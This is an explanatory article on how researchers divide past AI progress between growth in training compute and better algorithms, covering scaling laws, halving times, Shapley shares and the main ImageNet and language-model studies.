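# How much of past AI progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms: the published estimates

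## What it means to divide AI progress between compute and algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved greatly since 2012, both because developers have trained them with far more computation and because researchers have found methods that get more out of each unit of it. Several studies have estimated how much each contributed. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60–95% of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to greater compute and the other 5–40% to better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Epoch AI, the research organisation where both worked, summarises their result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

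Researchers have to infer these percentages. They choose a measure of performance, fit an equation that relates it to compute, data and publication date, and then choose a rule for dividing the credit. The two studies also treat growth in training data differently. Ho and colleagues count it as part of compute scaling, while Erdil and Besiroglu give it a separate share.

### Training compute and loss

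Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. For a language model, two quantities give a good estimate: the number of parameters N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of training tokens D, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the steps. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations again. The total is 6N per token, so

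C ≈ 6ND.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained the language model Chinchilla to test their predictions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives its approximate training compute, 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Researchers apply this formula differently. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included them. "Compute scaling" means growth in training compute from any cause, whether chips became cheaper or developers spent more.

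The usual measure of a language model's performance is its cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20 and a loss of about 3.0.

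Hoffmann and colleagues proposed an equation, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that gives the loss of a model from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted them to data reconstructed from a graph in the original paper and found that the original values matched those data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the equation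 gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

The same equation shows how a model can improve without more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With the refitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the equation that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as compute grows, because α and β are nearly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues put that ratio at around 20, which is what Chinchilla had. Gopher had about one token per parameter, too little data for its size. Ho and colleagues treat the discovery of the better balance as algorithmic progress, and calculate that it cut the compute needed for a given loss by a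 factor of two to four in the largest models of the time.

Compute has diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when developers allocate compute well, a model's loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A model that starts at a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute and 2.38 with a hundred times. Its perplexity would fall from 20.1 to 14.5 and then to 10.8, a drop of 5.6 points followed by one of 3.7.

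These equations are least reliable far from the training runs used to fit them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as training compute rose further above that of the runs used for the fit. Studies that compare models from 2012 with models from 2023 have to bridge a very large gap in compute.

### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

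In these studies, algorithmic progress means any change that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. This usually includes better training data as well as better model designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same improvement both as less compute for a fixed level of capability and as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of the first, since it came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

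The compute-equivalent gain applies this idea to a single innovation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculate it by estimating how much more training compute would produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and a new technique raises this to 70% with the same training compute. If they estimate that the model would have needed 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 70% without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a fixed result has a gain of 2. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, since teaching a model to use a calculator, for instance, helps with arithmetic and little else.

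Effective compute combines the two causes in one number by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They also measured a 25-fold fall over the same years in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because it applied the factor of 25, measured on one task, to AI in general.

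Multiplying the two factors also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter illustrates this assumption with a graph of capability against compute, in which a better algorithm moves the whole curve to the left by a fixed distance. If the new curve is steeper than the old one, the saving depends on how much compute the developer uses, so there is no single efficiency factor.

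Researchers usually express the speed of algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. This equals the doubling time of effective compute due to algorithms. With a halving time of eight months, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, a given result needs 2.8 times less compute after one year and about 23 times less after three.

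### From a rate to a share

A halving time describes how fast algorithms improved, but it isn't enough to calculate their share of progress, which also depends on how fast compute grew. Suppose algorithms improve with a halving time of eight months for four years. They double effective compute six times, a 64-fold gain. If training compute doubles every six months over the same period, it contributes eight doublings, and algorithms account for 6 of 14 doublings, or 43%. If training compute doubles only every two years, it contributes two doublings, and algorithms account for 6 of 8, or 75%.

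Algorithms' share of progress can therefore fall when developers start to spend more on compute, even if algorithms keep improving as fast as before. Ho and colleagues favour this explanation for the smaller share they attribute to algorithms in later years.

The percentages in this example are log shares. A log share is a factor's part of the growth in effective compute, counted in doublings or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose that training compute grows 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold. Effective compute grows 1,000-fold, which is three orders of magnitude. Compute supplied two of them and algorithms one, so the log share of compute is two-thirds. In general,

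log share of compute = log(growth in compute) / [log(growth in compute) + log(growth in efficiency)].

Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so dividing progress between them requires logarithms, which add up to a total. Each factor's share of that total is the same whether one counts in doublings or factors of ten, and regardless of which factor changed first. But these log shares don't measure performance. The steps from 1 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 units of effective compute count equally, even if the first transformed the model and the second barely changed it.

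### The Shapley share

Both Ho and colleagues and Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values to divide the gain in performance itself. This method from cooperative game theory splits a joint result among the players who produced it. An invented example shows the difficulty it addresses. As before, compute grows 100-fold and efficiency grows 10-fold. Accuracy on some test is 50% at the starting level of effective compute, 70% at 10 times that level, 76% at 100 times and 80% at 1,000 times, so the total gain is 30 percentage points.

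We can turn the old model into the new one by changing one factor at a time. If compute changes first, accuracy rises from 50% to 76%, and better algorithms add the last 4 points. If algorithms change first, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, and compute adds the last 10.

| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then algorithms | 26 points (87%) | 4 points (13%) |
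| Algorithms, then compute | 10 points (33%) | 20 points (67%) |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley share) | 18 points (60%) | 12 points (40%) |

Whichever factor is changed first gets credit for the large, easy gains at the bottom of the curve. Neither order is more correct, since compute and algorithms actually changed together. A factor's Shapley share is its average credit over every possible order. Erdil and Besiroglu use three factors (algorithms, compute and data), which gives six orders. Ho and colleagues use four, because they divide both scaling and algorithmic efficiency into a part for parameters and a part for data, which gives 24 orders. The method treats all factors alike, and the shares always add up to the whole gain.

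It also requires performance figures for models that nobody trained. In the example, one such figure is how accurate the old algorithms would have been with 100 times the compute. Researchers calculate these figures from their fitted equation, so a Shapley share can be no more reliable than that equation.

In this invented history, the log share of compute is 67% and the Shapley share is 60%. They differ because accuracy does not rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If it rose evenly, from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%, compute would account for 20 of the 30 points in either order, and the two shares would agree. The Shapley share can also be higher than the log share. If most of the improvement comes in the middle, with accuracies of 50%, 55%, 75% and 80%, compute accounts for 25 of the 30 points in either order, or 83%. With 100 times the compute and 10 times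 the efficiency, the Shapley share of compute can lie anywhere between 50% and 100%, depending only on the shape of the curve.

Smooth curves produce much smaller gaps. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, with a starting loss of 3.0 and the gain measured in perplexity, compute's Shapley share in this history is 66%, almost the same as its log share. Such curvature alone could not produce a range as wide as 60–95%, which Ho and colleagues obtained by comparing many different pairs of models. Their paper also gives compute's log share for the whole period from 2014 to 2023 as "slightly under two-thirds".

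The unit of performance matters too, because changing it changes the shape of the curve. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both add five points. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their calculation using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy, and the shares they attributed to compute and algorithms hardly changed.

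Other papers publish similar-looking percentages that measure different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also uses Shapley values, but it divides the variation in 793 language models' scores on a test called MMLU-Pro among scale, algorithmic progress common to all developers, and advantages of particular companies. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) concerns the time that people save on professional tasks when they work with newer models. It uses the relation between training compute and time taken to attribute 56% of the saving to compute, and assigns the remaining 44% to algorithms. That 44% includes everything that compute does not explain, including whatever users learned about working with the models.

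## Estimates for image classifiers on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. The standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the classifier's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct label is among its first five choices. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012, and most later entrants also used neural networks. Researchers have reported results on the same test ever since, so they can use those results to measure algorithmic progress over a long period.

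### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and 14 later models from open-source code, with nearly the same settings, and recorded how much compute each model used before it matched AlexNet's accuracy. They got the figures for EfficientNet, another model, from its developers. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their retrained AlexNet reached. The original AlexNet paper had reported 83.0%.

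They calculated a model's compute from the operations it needs per image, the number of images, and the number of epochs, or passes through the whole training set. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. The smallest version of EfficientNet needed only 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, so it made 22 times fewer passes and used half as many operations in each. Together these savings reduced the compute 44-fold. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, published the dates of the successive records:

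| Model | Date | Reduction in compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 44 |

A 44-fold fall in seven years is about five and a half halvings, and Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. The trend includes only the model that needed the least compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy at each date, and many newer models were not efficient at reaching it. VGG-11, for example, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach that accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

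AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time only about two months longer. The learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, had a larger effect on the estimate. Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly for the newer models instead of in sudden steps, which often increased the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without much effect on final accuracy. An overall gain two to four times smaller would have meant a halving time of 19 to 24 months.

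The 44-fold estimate may also be too low. Developers tuned later models for high final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a popular model from 2015, to a size better suited to that target, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 2.1. Their measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier models. They argued that the methods behind a new capability can save far more compute than later refinements, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more, because scaling up the older methods would have taken so much compute.

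Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's top-five accuracy of 92.9% to check that the result did not depend on AlexNet's level. The compute needed fell tenfold in about four years, with a halving time of 17 months. This second result is less secure than the first, because OpenAI's list of records gives the compute of the two models as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day), a ratio of 23 rather than 10. For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown estimated a 61-fold fall in three years, or a halving every six months.

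Hernandez and Brown's experiments measured only algorithmic efficiency, but the two figures they used to estimate effective compute imply that compute accounted for 80% of its growth between 2012 and 2018, on a log scale. They thought the figure for algorithms was probably too low, and were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

### Why the choice of threshold matters

A halving time measured at one level of accuracy applies at other levels only if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at each. Erdil and Besiroglu tested this by estimating the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy. It was 7.7 months at 60%, 7.5 at 70%, 6.7 at 80%, 5.35 at 84% and 0.67 at 88%. The last figure, about 20 days, would mean the compute needed to reach 88% fell roughly 250,000-fold in a year.

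The estimates hardly change between 60% and 80%, and nearly all of the elevenfold difference appears close to the best accuracy of the time. An older design may level off before it reaches a high target, however much compute it uses. The first design to reach that target then appears to have saved an enormous or even infinite amount of compute. A moderate increase in compute can bring the older design up to a low target, so the newer design's advantage appears smaller there.

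Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one equation to models at many levels of accuracy. They used the developers' originally published results instead of retraining the models, so their study is observational, while Hernandez and Brown's is experimental.

### The models in the data

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of 1,058 papers to study how far progress depended on computing power. It covered 166 ImageNet models, but only 62 came with enough information about computation. Among these 62, the number of operations in one pass through the network explained 43% of the variance in performance. A time trend, added as a simple measure of better algorithms, explained another 12%. Three years of the trend were worth a tenfold increase in compute, which means that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about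 every 11 months.

Those two percentages describe how well compute and date account for differences among models, including models from the same year, so they are not shares of progress. Compute here means the operations in a single pass, which leaves out how long the developers trained the model.

The extended dataset has 124 models. Few papers reported total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it for each model, mostly from the model's design, the size of its training set and the number of epochs. Where they lacked these details, they could use the training time and the speed of the hardware, and often assumed that developers had achieved 30% of peak speed.

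They included at most three of the best models from each paper so that no single paper would dominate the data. They left out re-implementations of earlier models because they found the reported performance unreliable and because newer software might have improved it. They also excluded models designed with neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs, because they expected such models to scale differently. This rule excludes EfficientNet, which set the final record in the earlier study.

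### The fitted equation

In their equation, accuracy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ, known as the sigmoid, rises from 0 towards 1 in an S-shaped curve. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low. C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, up to a scaling factor. With the values that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, they are

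C = 0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln(data).

Here t is the number of years since 2012. Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's, which the paper puts at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and data in multiples of AlexNet's 1.28 million training images. The two terms with t represent algorithmic progress. One makes each unit of compute more useful over time, and the other does the same for each training image. The full equation also has a random error term for differences the other terms don't explain.

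For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero. C is then 0.889 and D is 1.783, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%. A hundred times as much compute would raise the prediction to 71%. Five more years of algorithmic progress, with AlexNet's compute and data, would raise it to 73%.

The equation resembles the Chinchilla scaling law. When both sigmoids are close to 1, the error rate is approximately the sum of a part that shrinks with compute and a part that shrinks with data. The Chinchilla law uses model size where this equation uses compute, which fitted the image data better. The Chinchilla law's constants are also fixed, whereas the corresponding quantities in this equation fall from year to year as algorithms improve.

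The equation also shows how a high threshold can produce an absurd halving time. For a model trained on the standard 1.28 million images in 2012, unlimited compute would bring σ(C) to 1 but leave σ(D) at 0.856, which limits accuracy to 85.6%. By 2022 the limit would have risen only to 87.8%, so no amount of compute would get such a model to 88%.

The data alone were not enough to estimate all these coefficients reliably. More than half of the models had the same training set, as one of the researchers explained in a reply to comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the post that presented the results. There was therefore little variation for estimating the effect of more data. To address this, Erdil and Besiroglu used priors, which are assumptions made before fitting about the coefficients' likely values. Their priors were centred on zero and penalised values far from it. Without them,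 the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of the random resamples that they used to measure uncertainty.

### From the coefficients to a halving time

The halving time follows from the equation for C. One year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The time in which algorithms do as much as a doubling of compute is therefore

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years,

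or about 8.1 months. By the same reasoning, a tenfold increase in compute is worth 2.2 years of algorithmic progress, compared with the three years that Thompson and colleagues found.

Erdil and Besiroglu report a slightly longer halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. They got this figure by bootstrapping, which means they refit the equation to many random resamples of the data and averaged the resulting halving times. Because the halving time is a ratio, its average across resamples can differ from the ratio of the best estimates, particularly when a few resamples give very long halving times.

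They write that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by the equivalent of 100.96% each year, which means the budget grows by a factor of about 2.7, not that it doubles. The figure is the ratio of the two coefficients, α_year/α_compute, and its unit is the natural logarithm of compute, so an increase of 1.0096 multiplies compute by e^1.0096. This agrees with a halving time of eight to nine months.

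Over seven years, the compute needed would fall about 670-fold if it halved roughly every nine months, but only 38-fold if it halved every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown estimated. Epoch AI describes the two estimates as consistent because 16 months falls inside the later study's interval. That is a weak test, because the interval covers anything from a 10-fold to about a 13 million-fold reduction in seven years.

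One of Erdil and Besiroglu's two explanations for the difference is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, at which algorithmic gains look smaller. Their own estimates provide little support for this. They found a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and raising the threshold to 80% changed the halving time by only one month. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of models and from retraining models versus using published results.

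Their other explanation is that the retrained copies of old models benefited from modern software, such as better libraries for graphics processors, which made the old designs look more efficient than they had been. But Hernandez and Brown counted the operations in a training run, and faster software does not change that number. It could affect the later study where that study estimated compute from training time. Better training settings in the copies are a more plausible source of bias. Hernandez and Brown believed their version of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which would make the gain since 2012 look too small.

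### Shares for pairs of models

Erdil and Besiroglu used the fitted equation to calculate Shapley shares for 11 pairs drawn from six well-known models. AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 are the earlier models. BiT-L and the vision transformers ViT-H/14 and ViT-e came later and used larger training sets.

| Earlier model | Later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
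| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% |
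| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Algorithms account for 65–71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50 or ResNeXt-101, but 25–30% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later models. Epoch AI's summary of 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data is closest to the estimates in the three rows that cover the whole period, from AlexNet to BiT-L or a vision transformer.

Erdil and Besiroglu say that algorithms contributed between 25% and 70% of the progress in most cases. This range is the spread of the best estimates across different pairs of models, not a confidence interval for a single quantity. The shares would vary this much even if the equation were exactly right, because the pairs cover different years and different increases in compute and data. The pairs also overlap, so they are not 11 independent measurements.

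Compute alone never reaches two-thirds in the table; its highest share is 49.8%, from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Ho and colleagues count larger datasets as part of compute scaling in their language-model study, so a comparison with their results requires adding the compute and data columns. The sum ranges from 29% to 75% and exceeds two-thirds in four of the 11 pairs, all of which start from ResNet50 or ResNeXt-101. Part of the difference between the headline results for images and for language therefore comes from how the researchers classified data.

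The equation uses a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the share from algorithms falls because compute and data grew faster, not because algorithmic progress slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models, mostly from the later years, to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn that they cannot tell from the data whether the real rate was constant.

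They also split algorithmic progress into better use of compute and better use of data. The compute part accounts for 20–65% of the improvement, depending on the pair, and the data part for only 4–6%. The trend in data efficiency was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is consistent with Hernandez and Brown's finding that EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, which they called data efficiency, because the two studies use the term differently. An epoch is one pass over the same images, whereas the later study measures data by the number of different images. It therefore counts a model that needs fewer passes as using compute more efficiently.

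### How secure the shares are

When Erdil and Besiroglu switched from accuracy to log-odds, the share attributed to algorithms changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in any pair, and no factor's share changed by more than 2.4 points. But this check used the same fitted equation, so it could not reveal errors in the coefficients.

Those coefficients are hard to determine. The fitting procedure searches for the values that make the observed results most probable, and Erdil and Besiroglu found several solutions, far apart, that fitted almost equally well. In 2–5% of their resamples, depending on the exact form of the equation, the best fit was a different solution from the main one. They report that the priors stopped this, but that the coefficients' distributions still had more than one peak and were highly skewed. They ran only 100 resamples, so each end of a 95% interval depends on two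 or three of them. The paper also labels the intervals for the coefficients as 95% in one place and 90% in another.

The paper gives no intervals for the shares themselves, but a rough calculation shows they could be wide. The yearly gain in compute efficiency is estimated at 0.159, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.212. If the true value were 0.028 and the other coefficients stayed the same, algorithms' share of the progress between AlexNet and ResNet50 would fall from 65% to about 30%, and compute's share would rise to about 70%. This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because the coefficients tend to move together. Still, the finding that compute's share stays below half in every pair of models holds only for the best estimates.

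The data share has its own problems. Developers usually add data by training a model on a larger and more varied collection of images and then adjusting it on ImageNet, which is not the same as collecting more ImageNet pictures. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that adding a term to account for this did not improve the results.

The equation also assumes that compute and algorithmic efficiency can substitute for each other, but a new method may help only in large training runs. The data were not sufficient to test this assumption, because few developers combine old methods with very large amounts of compute, or new methods with very small amounts.

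Progress on ImageNet may not represent progress in computer vision as a whole. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the researchers called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" and said they had used it because newer and better tests have no results for older models. Developers can adapt their methods to the peculiarities of ImageNet without making them better at recognising other images. The equation would count such gains as algorithmic progress, so it would overstate the rate of useful improvement.

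A participant in the same discussion objected to treating compute and algorithms as separate causes, arguing that researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, so growth in compute also produces some of the progress that the equation attributes to algorithms. Another participant replied that most of these experiments are small and do not depend on ever larger training runs. Thompson and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about their own time trend, that algorithmic improvements may require more computing power. The ImageNet data include only the compute used to train each published model, not the compute used to discover its methods.

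## How the halving time for language models was estimated

To estimate how fast algorithms for language models improved, Ho and colleagues adapted the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. They gathered results for about 231 models on three standard collections of text, rather than retraining old models, and fitted an equation relating a model's loss to its size, training data and publication date. The paper came out in March 2024 and was revised for that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but the researchers' preferred equation gives 8.4 months in the March version and 6.1 in the NeurIPS version.

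### Adding dates to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. It treats a model from 2014 and a model from 2022 alike if they have the same number of parameters N and training tokens D. To allow for better algorithms, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, including fractions of a year, and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. If β′ were 0.69, for example, effective data would double every year, so a model could learn as much from one billion tokens as a model published a year earlier could from two billion.

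Putting these effective values into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)).

The exponents α_param and β_data describe how the loss falls as developers add parameters and data. The coefficients α_year and β_year describe how the loss falls from one year to the next when parameters and data stay the same. Dividing each yearly coefficient by the matching exponent gives the growth rates, α′ = α_year/α_param and β′ = β_year/β_data.

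D is the number of tokens in the training set. It stays the same when developers train on the same text several times, although each pass uses more compute. The formula C ≈ 6ND therefore matches the real compute only for models trained for a single pass.

The equation also assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues tested this by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. They tried every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the change when they set it at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster with the other dates. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

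### From the coefficients to a halving time

Let T_N be the time in which better algorithms double effective parameters, and T_D the time in which they double effective data. A quantity that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / g years, so

T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2.

Training compute is proportional to the product of N and D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Its doubling time is therefore

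T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1.

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. This doubling time, T_C, is also the halving time.

The NeurIPS version gives these estimates:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α_param | 0.083 | Effect of more parameters |
| α_year | −0.001 | Yearly progress in using parameters |
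| β_data | 0.030 | Effect of more data |
| β_year | 0.038 | Yearly progress in using data |

Effective parameters grow at a rate of −0.001/0.083, or −0.012 a year, which means that they shrink by about 1%. Effective data grow at a rate of 0.038/0.030, or 1.267 a year, which is a 3.5-fold increase. The two rates add up to 1.255, and the halving time is

ln 2 / 1.255 = 0.55 years,

or about 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months, the median of 100 bootstrap resamples. Rounding in the published coefficients can't explain the whole difference, since it allows only values between about 6.4 and 6.9 months. The rest can arise from the resampling, as with the estimate for images.

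The formula counts a doubling of effective data as a doubling of effective compute. This is correct if developers have divided their compute optimally between parameters and data. Doubling either one doubles the compute, and at the optimal balance both lower the loss by about the same amount, since otherwise developers could do better by shifting compute from one to the other. For a model with far too much data for its size, doubling effective data lowers the loss much less than doubling compute does.

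Ho and colleagues also calculated the halving time numerically. They worked out how much the loss would fall if developers doubled their compute and divided it optimally between parameters and training tokens, and then how long algorithms would take to lower the loss by the same amount. The result was again 6.1 months. In the March version, the numerical method gave 8.6 months, compared with 8.4 from the algebraic one. This close agreement confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real models, because both calculations use the same fitted coefficients. The numerical one also assumes the optimal balance, while the ratio of tokens to parameters in the actual models varied by more than five orders of magnitude.

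The fitted exponents, 0.083 and 0.030, also imply that a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 1.8 times as many parameters and 5.4 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues' nearly equal exponents imply increasing both by a factor of about three. Ho and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not reliable enough to guide such decisions.

### Choosing among 90 specifications

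Ho and colleagues compared 15 models that add publication dates to the scaling law in different ways. The models differ in whether algorithms improve the use of parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients can vary between the three benchmarks (collections of text). In some, the exponents change over time, or differ between transformers (the neural-network design behind most current language models) and other designs.

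They fitted each of the 15 structures with six strengths of regularisation, giving 90 specifications. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, which makes an equation less likely to fit random variation in the data.

The researchers compared the candidate equations using leave-one-out cross-validation. For each equation, they removed one language model from the data, fitted the equation to the others and used it to predict the missing model's loss. They repeated this for every language model and averaged the squared errors. An equation with many coefficients can fit known results well merely because it is flexible, but that flexibility does not help it predict a result that was left out.

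The table shows seven of the equations, each with the regularisation that gave its lowest error in the NeurIPS version. Ho and colleagues included Model 16 for comparison, but it was not one of the 15 candidates.

| Equation | Main assumption | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7 (preferred) | Both parameter and data efficiency improve, at the same rates on all benchmarks | 0.0468 |
| Model 8 | Only data efficiency improves | 0.0467 |
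| Model 9 | Only parameter efficiency improves | 0.0461 |
| Model 10 | As model 7, but with separate rates for each benchmark | 0.0422 |
| Model 13 | As model 7, but with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0438 |
| Model 14 | Algorithms change only the exponents | 0.0514 |
| Model 16 | No algorithmic progress | 0.0629 |

The equation labeled Model 16 has a clearly larger error than the others, so a language model's publication date helps to predict its loss even when its size and training data are known. Most of the other equations have similar errors.

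Ho and colleagues preferred model 7, in which the constants A and B differ between the three benchmarks and everything else is the same. Model 10 predicted better, but it has more coefficients and gives a separate rate of progress for each benchmark. Model 7 gives a single rate, which is easier to interpret. In their March version, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0486 for model 7 and 0.0485 for model 10. After they corrected the data, the gap grew to about 0.048 against 0.042, though they still described the two as performing "essentially as well".

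The revised paper also repeats the claim that model 7 outperforms the three structures with different or changing exponents, which include model 13. That was true of the March results, but in the NeurIPS results model 13 has a lower error than model 7 at every strength of regularisation. The case for model 7 therefore rests on its simplicity rather than on better predictions.

Model 7 explains about 91% of the variation in the losses it predicts, but its errors for individual language models are large. An average squared error of 0.047 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the loss, or 24% in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. The typical error for one language model is therefore about as large as the effect of two years of progress, so the method needs many models.

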